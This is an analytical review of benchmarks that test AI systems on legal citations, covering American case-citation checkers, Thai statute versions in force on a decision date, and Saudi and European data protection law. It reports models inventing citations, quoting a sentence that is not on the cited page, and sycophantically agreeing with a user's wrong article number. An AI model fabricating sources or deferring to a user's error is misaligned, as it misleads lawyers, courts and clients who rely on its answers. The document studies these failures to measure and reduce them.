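The test used 390 of the texts. Recall here is the share of errors found, and precision the share of flags that were right.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | – |
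| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 35.1% |

For every 100 errors in the texts, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20. A lawyer checking a draft before filing it might prefer GPT-5, because missing an invented case could have serious consequences. A court clerk with hundreds of briefs to screen would probably choose Claude Code. The comparison doesn't show which model is better at the task, because the two also used different tools and instructions.

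Some false alarms were minor. If a model flagged both an invented case and the quotation attributed to it, the second flag counted as wrong because the instructions said to report only the citation. Other flags turned out to be right. GPT-5 flagged two errors in one brief, which had "Fuentes v. Shervin" instead of Fuentes v. Shevin and "587 U.S. 460" instead of 567 U.S. 460. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key for such errors, but they looked for them only among GPT-5's flags, which may have raised its score slightly relative to the other models' scores.

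The next table gives recall for each type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented address | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched address | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
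| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 45.8% |

These percentages fit a test with 314 errors, of which GPT-5 missed 49. About 25 of the missed errors were wrong pinpoints, 22 were misrepresentations and two were misquotations. If wrong pinpoints were excluded, recall would be about 91% for GPT-5 and 74% for Claude Code.

Liu and colleagues list misquotations among the types of error that models struggle with. That is fair for the weaker models, but GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations. The weaker models may have searched the opinions too little. Qwen3-8B spent 48% of its steps looking up citations and 15% searching inside opinions, while GPT-5 spent 25% and 37%.

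Running out of steps also lowered GPT-5's recall. It reached the limit in 29.5% of its runs, and Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of its misses to this. The agent takes about 15 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt has only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000, so checking a whole brief this way could be slow and expensive, and the agent would have far more to keep track of.

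### Wrong page numbers

In an earlier draft, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong pinpoints. In a blog post on that draft, they attributed this to a lack of access to information rather than the model's ability, because free databases often leave out the printed page numbers. In the October version, the agent's search tool gives the printed page of each match when the stored opinion includes page markers. This probably accounts for much of the rise to 52.8%.

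In one run, the agent checked a brief that quoted two phrases from Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter and cited pages 608–09. It found both phrases in CourtListener's copy, but that copy had no page markers. At step 28, a web search turned up a document that placed one phrase on page 608 and the other on page 605. The agent left the page number unresolved and didn't flag the citation.

However, missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, so a perfect checker would have found about 80% of the wrong pinpoints if they were spread evenly across the opinions. Claude Code's 3.6% may have more to do with not using the search tool that reports printed pages.

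*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) provides better evidence. Verma gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. He substituted an unrelated case in some citations and changed only the page in others. The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in citations from opinions and 52–83% in those from briefs.

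In one example, a court had quoted an earlier decision, about investors in a Trump casino, as saying that statements must be "analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence from page 371 that isn't there. About two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar explanation, which could easily persuade a busy reader.

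GPT-5 missed some wrong page numbers in citations that included a quotation. In 92% of these cases, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a text search would have caught nearly all of the errors. It makes sense to have ordinary code check the quotations and leave the model to judge the claims.

Verma also tried stricter instructions that told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the same subject. The table shows the results for court opinions.

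| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter instructions | Valid citations flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

The stricter instructions also made every model more likely to flag valid citations, though the increase was slight for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the missed errors may not have been errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

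### Cases missing from the database

About 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected were not in CourtListener. Most of these used Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers, such as 2006 WL 644442, which each service assigns to decisions in its own database. The test included 132 correct citations that were not in CourtListener, and the systems differed greatly in how they treated them.

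| System | Correct but missing citations flagged as false |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | about 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly treated a failed lookup as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere, confirming 40 of the 132 through other sources and leaving 33 undecided. For Walters v. Benedict College, a South Carolina decision cited as 2006 WL 644442, it found a document from another federal court that gave the same number. Claude Code tended to look for the opinion itself, which can confirm that a case exists without confirming its number.

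The benchmark makes this decision easier than it is in practice. Liu and colleagues did not alter any citation that was missing from CourtListener, and their invented addresses all use nonexistent reporters. A system that never flagged a missing Westlaw number would lose no points on this test, but it would let every invented one through in a real brief. A Pennsylvania lawyer made such an error by citing Tinch v. Video Industrial Services as 2019 WL 1396975, which is the number of an unrelated New York case.

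Gaps in a database can also distort research on hallucination. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) corrects an earlier finding that models had hallucinated 13–21% of their citations to statutes. The database used to check the citations had rejected 54 different ones from one system, but all 54 were real provisions missing from the database. A fuller database rejected only four of 1,108 citations.

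A complete public database would help people as well as programs. American federal courts charge for documents by the page, and a search in a commercial database can cost up to $100. Canada has CanLII, a free database with nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal has said that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. As of May 2026, though, CanLII didn't allow AI agents to use it.

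### Whether the case supports the claim

In *When Citations Mislead?*, their test with New York decisions, Demir and Canbaz gave each model the full opinion, so access was not a problem. In a typical claim, a court held that making a terroristic threat is an offence for which a judge can set bail.

LePhantomCite first collected more than 700 bracketed notes from 85 real briefs and kept 180 as examples of style. A model then wrote 849 accurate notes about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, along with false versions of those notes. Half of the final 3,396 claims contradict the opinion, a quarter concern something the opinion doesn't address, and a quarter are accurate. A system that always answered "contradicted" would therefore score 50%.

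The most serious mistake is to accept a claim that the opinion doesn't support. If $y$ is the right label and $\hat y$ the model's answer, Demir and Canbaz define the false entailment rate as

$$
\mathrm{FER}=P(\hat y=\text{supported}\mid y\neq\text{supported})
$$

The table divides this rate between the two kinds of false claim.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted | Unaddressed claims accepted |
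|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to extract the sample notes and seem to have used it to write the claims too. Llama accepted few claims that contradicted the opinion, but it accepted nearly half of those that the opinion didn't address. It was right about only 24% of the claims that mentioned a precedent the opinion never cited, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash. Searching the opinion for the precedent's name would have settled most of these claims.

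Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But a simple majority vote would be right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone, because at least four models were wrong about 158 claims.

Some of the hardest claims are debatable. One described a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The opinion says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Most models answered "supported", but the correct answer in the key is "not found". Demir and Canbaz object that the models relied on outside knowledge instead of the text. Requiring models to use only the text is reasonable for a test of reading, but a lawyer would probably consider the description accurate.

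These scores are much higher than those for misrepresentation in LePhantomCite, where only GPT-5 found more than two thirds of the errors. Demir and Canbaz gave the models one claim at a time, along with the right opinion, while Liu and colleagues' agents had to pick out the claims and find the opinions themselves.

### When most citations are genuine

About a quarter of LePhantomCite's citations are false. Liu and colleagues chose to include many errors and note that real documents contain fewer. In their drafting experiment, the rate of false citations was about 1% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and about 7% for GPT-5.1, counting only invented and mismatched citations. When errors are rarer, a larger share of a system's flags will be false alarms, even if the system works just as well.

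Let $\pi$ be the share of citations that are false, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of correct citations that the system flags. Its precision is

$$
p=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}
$$

Liu and colleagues don't report $f$, but rearranging the formula gives an estimate. For GPT-5, with $r=0.844$, $p=0.408$ and $\pi=1107/4499\approx0.246$,

$$
f=\frac{r\pi(1-p)}{p(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.844\times0.246\times0.592}{0.408\times0.754}\approx0.40
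$$

The same calculation gives about 0.064 for Claude Code. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 citations, on the assumption that each flag concerns a different citation, the mix of errors matches the benchmark's, and neither rate changes when errors become rarer.

| False citations in 1,000 | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
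|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (as in the benchmark) | 208 | 301 | 41% | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| 50 | 42 | 380 | 10% | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% | 6 | 64 | 9% |

The 40% figure for GPT-5 is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues scored passages of text, and one citation can produce several flags. Verma measured the rate directly and found that GPT-5 flagged 12–14% of valid citations when it had the right text. Even at 14%, only about 6% of its flags would be right if 1% of citations were false.

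A system with low precision can still save work. In the last row, someone who checked every citation Claude Code flagged would look up 70 citations instead of 1,000 and find six of the ten false ones. But a judge who treated each flag as proof would wrongly accuse someone about nine times in ten, and a lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would still file the other four false ones.

The same arithmetic has misled researchers outside law. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in survey papers about AI were fabricated. A second check, using reference lists from the source files of 50 surveys, put the rate at about 0.14%. At that rate, a detector that caught every fabricated reference and wrongly flagged 1% of the real ones would raise about seven false alarms for each fabrication.

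## Thai statutes: citing the version in force on the day

A published court opinion seldom changes, but a legislature can rewrite a section of a statute and keep its number, so a model can cite the right section but rely on the wrong version of the law. *NitiBench+*, a November 2026 test of Thai law, measures how much this matters. Its 1,670 items come from decisions by Thailand's Supreme Court, Constitutional Court and Supreme Administrative Court between 1949 and 2026. Each item gives the facts of a case and the date of the decision, and the model must give the outcome, the reasoning and the applicable sections.

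The researchers also assembled 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 statute sections. For each section that a court relied on, they have the wording in force on the day of the decision and, unless parliament has since repealed it, the wording in force on 1 September 2026. They tested models in three main settings: closed-book, with a tool that searches the law in force on the day, and with the court's sections supplied in the prompt.

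### A sister's claim

In one case, a woman insured under the Social Security Act died with no spouse, children or living parents, and she had named no beneficiary. Her sister claimed the lump sum that the social security fund pays in place of an old-age pension. Section 77 quater lists the heirs who may receive it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a sister was not one of them.

The Office of the Council of State of Thailand's *Social Security Act, B.E. 2533 (1990)*, an English translation of the older law, confirms that the section named only children, a husband or wife, and parents. Thailand's legislature rewrote the section a year after the ruling, and the new text is in the Office's *Social Security Act (No. 4), B.E. 2558 (2015)*.

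| Section 77 quater | Who receives the lump sum | Could the sister claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 October 2015 | children, husband or wife, parents | no |
| Since 20 October 2015 | the same people and anyone the insured person named in writing; if there are none, full brothers and sisters come first | yes |

The model wrongly placed the sister first in line when the researchers gave it the current text, but produced the correct answer when they gave it the older text. A program that looked up the citation would have accepted both answers, because section 77 quater exists. It would also have accepted a quotation from the newer text, because the wording matches the current statute exactly. A checker can find the error only by comparing the date of the case with the dates each version was in force.

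A program that checks Thai citations has to convert years, because Thai laws and judgments use the Buddhist Era, which runs 543 years ahead. A decision from 2557, for example, dates from 2014. Section labels also vary. Both English translations print "77 quarter", so a search for "77 quater" would find nothing. The 2015 Act relabelled section 61 bis as section 61/1. In the translation of that Act, a provision that supposedly replaces part of section 56 inserts a new section 57 instead, apparently by mistake. Both translations carry a notice that only the Thai original has legal force.

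### How often cited law has changed

The researchers checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts or groups of courts. In 79,394 of them (50.7%), the court cited at least one section that parliament has since amended or repealed.

| Court | Decisions | Cite law since amended | Cite law since repealed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
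| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

A decision with both kinds of change counts as repealed. The Supreme Court's figure is high partly because its decisions go back to 1935, and the Constitutional Court's because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017. A whole decision also counts as changed if a single section it cites has changed. In the benchmark, 71% of items cite some law that has changed, although 65% of individual citations still lead to the same text.

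These changes cause false alarms in a program that checks citations only against current law. Of the 9,223 citations in the benchmark, 1,263 (14%) are to law that parliament has since repealed, so the program could report genuine citations by Thailand's highest courts as invented. Another 1,934 (21%) are to sections whose text has since changed, so a faithful quotation of the old text would look like a misquotation. These shares may differ for court decisions in general, because the researchers chose cases partly by whether the law had changed. Comparing a quotation with the current text on an official website, as the Texas State Law Library recommends, works for questions about today's law but not for older cases.

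Tests of language models go out of date in the same way. The researchers had built an earlier benchmark on the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law. One of these citations was to the section on the minimum age for marriage, which changed when Thailand introduced marriage equality in 2025.

They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it uses. In 44 of them, the answers cite statutes at least in part, but only nine record which version an answer relies on.

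That conclusion is slightly too strong. *LexKairos* (2026), a Chinese benchmark and one of the 53, includes a task in which a model must name the version of a statute in force on a given date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes another of the 53, which asks models to recite provisions of Chinese law as they stood at a particular time, using 13 amended versions of three statutes. The researchers may have meant that no benchmark grades a full answer to a legal problem against the version in force. Either way, version checks are rare and very recent.

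### The cost of reading the current text

To measure how much the wrong version hurts performance, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) the sections the court had cited. One run used the text in force on the day of the decision, and the other used the current text.

Three language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 by the rules Thailand's Bar Council uses for its examinations, and the median grade was the final score. An answer with the wrong outcome can get at most 4 points, however good its reasoning. The researchers also calculated citation F1 by comparing the sections each answer cited with those the court cited.

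| What has happened to the law since the decision | Items | Points lost by reading the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, new wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, new rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

An amendment that changed only the wording did not change the answer. In 1976, section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code divided a divorcing couple's property equally between "the man and the woman". The 2025 text divides it equally between the spouses, so each still gets half.

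A small edit to section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act changed whom it protects. The section protects people who acquired property in good faith before a bankruptcy petition. The 1941 text protected them against "the two preceding sections", 114 and 115. The 1999 text mentions only section 115, so it no longer protects a buyer whose purchase a court has cancelled under section 114.

When the rule had changed, citation F1 fell by only 0.04, mostly because the score counts a citation as right if the section number matches, whichever version the model read. A model that awards the money to the sister under section 77 quater gets full credit for that citation. Repealed law is different because the current statutes no longer contain its text. Over all items, including those with repealed law, the models' F1 was 0.05 to 0.14 lower with the current text.

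A loss of 0.45 points out of 10 is modest, and the sister's case is not typical. On the amended items, the models reached the court's outcome in 57.6% of answers with the current text and in 59.2% with the older text. If the items with new wording contributed nothing to that difference, the rate on the others was about three percentage points higher with the older text. Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning in answers that had the right outcome, which can still mislead a reader who wants to know why a claim succeeds.

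Better models lost more points, and Muse Glimmer, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 on amended law as a whole and 1.35 on repealed law. The researchers expect the penalty to grow as models improve, because strong models base their answers on the text they are given. This is plausible, but they didn't run the comparison on the leading proprietary models, which have memorized far more Thai law and might detect that a supplied text is too new for the case.

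### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

If large edits did most of the harm, a program could compare two versions of a section and warn the user when they differed a lot. The researchers tested this idea with a distance based on trigrams, which are sequences of three characters. It resembles the measure that Abdelaal and colleagues used to compare verses, but it counts trigrams instead of words and subtracts the result from 1. If $G_{\text{old}}$ holds the trigrams of the older wording and $G_{\text{new}}$ those of today's, then

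$$
d=1-\frac{|G_{\text{old}}\cap G_{\text{new}}|}{|G_{\text{old}}\cup G_{\text{new}}|}
$$

The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no trigram. Suppose a section contains 400 different trigrams, and parliament changes "may sue" to "may not sue". The edit removes at most one trigram and adds at most five, so the distance is at most 6/405, or about 0.015, even though the rule has been reversed. Replacing "husband or wife" with "spouse" throughout a section would give a much larger distance but might not change anyone's rights.

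The next table divides the amended items at the median distance, 0.24.

| Kind of amendment | Points lost, smaller edits | Points lost, larger edits |
|---|---|---|
| New wording only | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| New rule | 0.21 | 0.54 |

A warning based on size would miss small edits that changed a rule and flag large ones that made almost no difference. Size is still somewhat useful, because among amendments that changed a rule, larger ones did more harm, and across all amended items the correlation between distance and loss was 0.35.

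To decide whether an amendment changed the rule, someone has to read both versions with the question in mind. The researchers write in one place that they did this by hand and in another that "the judge" did it, which would mean a language model did. If a model chose the labels, some of them may be wrong.

### Choosing the right date

*NitiBench+* chooses the version of a statute by the date of the court's decision. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that courts usually apply the law in force when the events happened, with exceptions such as a newer rule that protects people's rights better. A dispute can take years to reach a supreme court, and if parliament amended a section in the meantime, the benchmark may supply a text that the court didn't apply. *NitiBench+* acknowledges that courts look to the time of the events and reports that they rarely cited laws that had already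 been repealed. It gives no figure for sections that parliament amended between the events and the decision.

The date of an event doesn't always determine which version of a law applies, because an amending law can include rules that cover earlier events. The 2015 Thai Act caps the surcharge on an employer's late contributions at the amount of those contributions, and section 43 applies the cap to employers who already owed money when the Act took effect. The Act has no such rule for the lump sum that the sister claimed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that a binding court ruling can change what a provision means without changing its wording. A comparison of texts can't detect that kind of change.

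In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to write 312 questions about German statutes that include the date of the events. Experts then checked the questions. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but a rule that took effect that August would have allowed it. In another, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but a model trained only on the law before January 2025 would probably answer that a signed letter is required.

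Without retrieval, the models did badly on recent amendments like the one about email. Prior and colleagues had a program find the date in each question and search only the versions in force at that time, which substantially improved answers to every type of question. Web search helped less consistently, and on questions about past events it made models favour newer law.

Such a filter needs a collection of old versions. Germany has no official collection that a program can read, so the researchers relied on a private website. Having a model rebuild a section from its amendments is not yet a good substitute. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models reproduced the amended text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

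The Thai researchers also filtered by date, using their program rather than the model. For the 13 open-weight models, searching the law in force on the day instead of current law raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. Supplying the right text directly raised scores more, mainly because the search often failed. It found the court's sections 48% of the time, compared with 40% when searching current law.

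### Invented sections

The researchers ran 33 models on 500 of the items and looked up the sections they cited. These are some of the closed-book results.

| Model | Cited sections that don't exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
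| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

If Claude Fable 5.1's true rate of inventing sections were even 0.05%, a sample of this size would have contained at least one invented section about 95% of the time. Not all proprietary models are this reliable. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which had extra legal training, invented about one section in nine.

Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 (82%) name a law that doesn't exist. The other 3,606 cite a nonexistent section of a real law. Most of the invented laws came from the two Nemotron Nano models. Wrong section numbers may make up the smaller share because many of them match a real section and so aren't counted as invented. The Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,500 numbered sections, so a model that guesses a number below that will nearly always cite a real one. A guessed volume and page for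 an American case is much less likely to match the start of an opinion.

The researchers left out citations they couldn't check against their collection, including references without a section number, amending acts, ministerial regulations, royal decrees missing from the collection, and sections of repealed laws whose text they lack. A real law missing from their collection therefore never counts as invented, which avoids the false alarms caused by cases missing from CourtListener.

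But a ministerial regulation that a model invented doesn't count either. The government has issued 4,440 ministerial regulations and 3,299 royal decrees since 2002, so these are a large part of Thai law. The researchers don't report how many citations they excluded. The zero for Claude Fable 5.1 means it invented none of the sections the program could check.

### Real sections and the right ones

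Models that almost never invent a section still often cite different sections than the court did. The table gives the range of citation F1 for the 13 proprietary models.

| Setting | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.26–0.60 |
| With the search tool | 0.46–0.66 |
| With the court's sections supplied | 0.86–0.92 |

The closed-book range leaves out GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which scored 0.12. With the search tool, all 13 models had an invention rate that rounds to 0.0%, but none had an F1 above 0.66. A program that only checked whether each cited section exists would have found almost no errors in any model's answers.

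An answer can cite every section the court relied on and still have an F1 near 0.5 because it also cites others. If the court relied on three sections and a model cites eight, including those three, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its F1 is 0.55. Claude Fable 5.1's answers with the search tool followed this pattern, with an average recall of 0.88 and precision of 0.39. Many of the extra sections may be relevant. When an answer cited all of the court's sections and an even larger number of extra ones, 78% of the extra ones came from the same law as one of the court's. These answers also scored 0.45 points above the model's average.

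GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 with the search tool (0.66), but Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score (7.78 out of 10), with an F1 of 0.52. For a typical model, answers with an F1 of at least 0.75 scored 2.3 points higher than answers that cited none of the court's sections. The grading explains part of that link, because the graders could see the citations and the rules reward correct ones. But citations accounted for only 13% of the variation in score among a model's answers.

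A model's F1 score can therefore be too low when it cites extra but relevant sections, and is too high when it cites the right section but reads the wrong version. To know whether a citation supports an answer, a person still has to read the text in force on the day.

### When a search tool makes answers worse

The search tool improved the scores of 27 of the 33 models, by between 0.21 and 2.60 points. The other six did worse with it than from memory.

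| Model | Closed-book | With the search tool | Sections supplied | Searches per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |
| Pathumma 8B Think | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0.0 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 1.74 | 1.54 | 2.77 | 0.4 |
| THaLLE 0.2 8B | 1.18 | 1.10 | 2.62 | 0.0 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.90 | 0.0 |

Four of them never used the tool, and Typhoon-S used it on only about a third of the items. Pathumma searched regularly but apparently couldn't use what it found. All six scored higher when the researchers put the court's sections in the prompt, so they could make some use of legal text.

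Not searching explains why a model didn't improve, but not why it got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to the tool taking up space in the prompt without adding any law. The required citation format may also have contributed. In the closed-book setting a model could name a law and a section, but in the other settings it had to copy an identifier from the text it had received, and a model that never searched had none to copy. OpenThaiGPT's citation F1 on the full benchmark fell from 0.02 in the closed-book setting to zero with the tool.

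Extra training can also stop a model from searching. OpenThai 2.0 Legal is Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with further training on Thai legal text. The original model searched 2.9 times per item and scored 1.45 with the tool, while the legal version never searched and scored 0.87. From memory, the two were almost equal. Legal training had a better effect on GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which searched 16.1 times per item, compared with 10.3 for its base model, and scored 0.63 points higher. From memory, it did no better than the base model.

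DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that searched about 18 times per item, gained the most. Its score rose from 3.79 to 6.39, matching its score with the court's sections in the prompt. The strongest proprietary models gained less because they could already reproduce much of the law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, higher than any open-weight model in any setting.

### What limits answers that start from the right text

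When the prompt includes the court's sections, the models don't have to find them. The proprietary models scored between 5.36 and 8.04 under this condition and reached the court's outcome in 72–92% of their answers. The open-weight models scored between 1.90 and 6.38 and reached the court's outcome in 39–79%. Since all the models had the same text, most of the remaining difference must come from how well they apply a rule to the facts.

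To answer the sister's case, a model has to do more than quote section 77 quater accurately. It has to treat a list of heirs in a social security law as excluding everyone not on it. It also has to take account of section 24, which restricts the fund to paying benefits under the Act, and work out whether the ordinary rules of inheritance apply as well.

Lawyers can disagree about such questions, so a low score doesn't always mean poor reasoning. The Central Labour Court, which heard the sister's case before it reached the Supreme Court, decided that the lump sum was part of the dead woman's estate and passed to her heirs under the Civil and Commercial Code. A model that gave the same answer would get at most 4 points out of 10.

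## Saudi and European data protection law: saying that a provision does not exist

In every case in the Thai benchmark, a court had applied some section of a statute, so "no such provision" was never the right answer, but in practice it often is. For example, a manager in Riyadh who has read about European law may ask which article of the Saudi law gives customers a certain right, when no article does. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, put questions like this to three models in July 2026. The questions covered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43.

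### Four kinds of question

Each law had 60 questions, and each question had an Arabic and an English version.

| Kind | Number per law | Illustration | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 24 | Which article of the GDPR governs erasure? | Article 17 |
| True premise | 9 | Does Article 17 of the GDPR govern erasure? | yes |
| False premise | 9 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification to the supervisory authority? | no |
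| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach? | none |

Article 20 of the GDPR covers portability, the right to take one's data from one service to another. Breach notification is in Article 33. Article 20 of the Saudi law does cover breaches, so the same question about that law would have the opposite answer.

The trap question is hard because its premise is nearly right. The Saudi law requires organisations to report breaches, but the 72-hour deadline is in the law's implementing regulations. Other trap questions were about a five-year limit on keeping data, rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, and Article 32 of the Saudi law, which a later royal decree repealed.

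Alrajeh tested three free models: Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super. The instructions allowed them to answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure. Either reply to a trap question counted as correct, so the test doesn't distinguish a model that identifies a missing provision from one that is only unsure. Limits on free use ended the experiment after 372 of the planned 720 answers, only 55 of them from Gemini.

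### Results by law and language

A false citation here is a wrong article, a nonexistent one or the repealed one.

| Model | GDPR: all correct | GDPR: false citations | GDPR: retrieval correct | Saudi law: all correct | Saudi law: false citations | Saudi law: retrieval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 89% | 2% | 100% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 8% | 94% | 32% | 38% | 7% |
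| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 42% | 40% |

A program that answered "no such article" to everything would get the 18 traps right, or 30% of the questions on each law, and make no false citations. On the Saudi law, Nemotron and GPT-OSS did about as well as that program. Gemini did better, but its 40% on retrieval is probably based on only about ten answers.

The language of the question made little difference. Nemotron was right on 63% of the English questions and 58% of the Arabic ones, while GPT-OSS did better in Arabic, so asking about Saudi law in English doesn't solve the problem. Alrajeh concludes that the models had seen far more text about the GDPR in training. This is the most likely explanation, but comparing only two laws can't rule out others, such as the Saudi law's recent amendments.

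The models seem to have known roughly where some provisions were. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, compared with about 14% if another article were picked at random. The models also overused a few articles, such as Article 13, on what organisations must tell people about the use of their data, which they wrongly cited 12 times. None of the 15 answers to traps about rights with well-known article numbers in the GDPR gave the GDPR number.

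Alrajeh suggests that a program could turn nearly all these errors into warnings by looking up each cited article. The program would have to display the article's subject as well as confirm that the article exists. Article 13 does exist, so a reader who had asked about something else would need to see its subject to notice the mismatch. Alrajeh compiled a list of the Saudi articles and their subjects that would make this easy.

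Models abstained on 89% of the GDPR trap questions but only 50% of the Saudi ones. They did worst on questions about deadlines in the Saudi regulations, giving a false citation in six of nine answers. Two of the four answers about the repealed Article 32 described its contents as if it were in force. These samples are very small, and stronger models may do better, since the best ones almost never invented a section of Thai law.

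### Agreeing with a wrong article number

A model fails a trap question by inventing a false citation, but it can fail a false-premise question just by agreeing with the one the user supplied. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model accepts a user's mistake.

The models accepted the wrong article in 19% of 52 answers and rejected it in 63%. They confirmed only 58% of the correct pairings. Because they accepted correct pairings more often than wrong ones, they were not simply agreeing with everything and had some ability to distinguish the right article from the wrong one.

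Some of the wrong agreement could come from ignorance rather than sycophancy. To tell them apart, one could first ask a model which GDPR article governs breach notification, without suggesting a number. If it answers 33 but later agrees that the article is 20, it has deferred to the user. If it can't answer, its later agreement may have been a guess. Alrajeh doesn't report such a comparison.

The 19% may also understate the problem, because "Does Article 20 govern breach notification?" asks the model to judge the premise. People are more likely to write "Summarise our duties to report breaches under Article 20", which assumes it. Dahl and colleagues' questions likewise assumed the existence of dissents that no judge had written, and GPT-4 accepted most of these premises.

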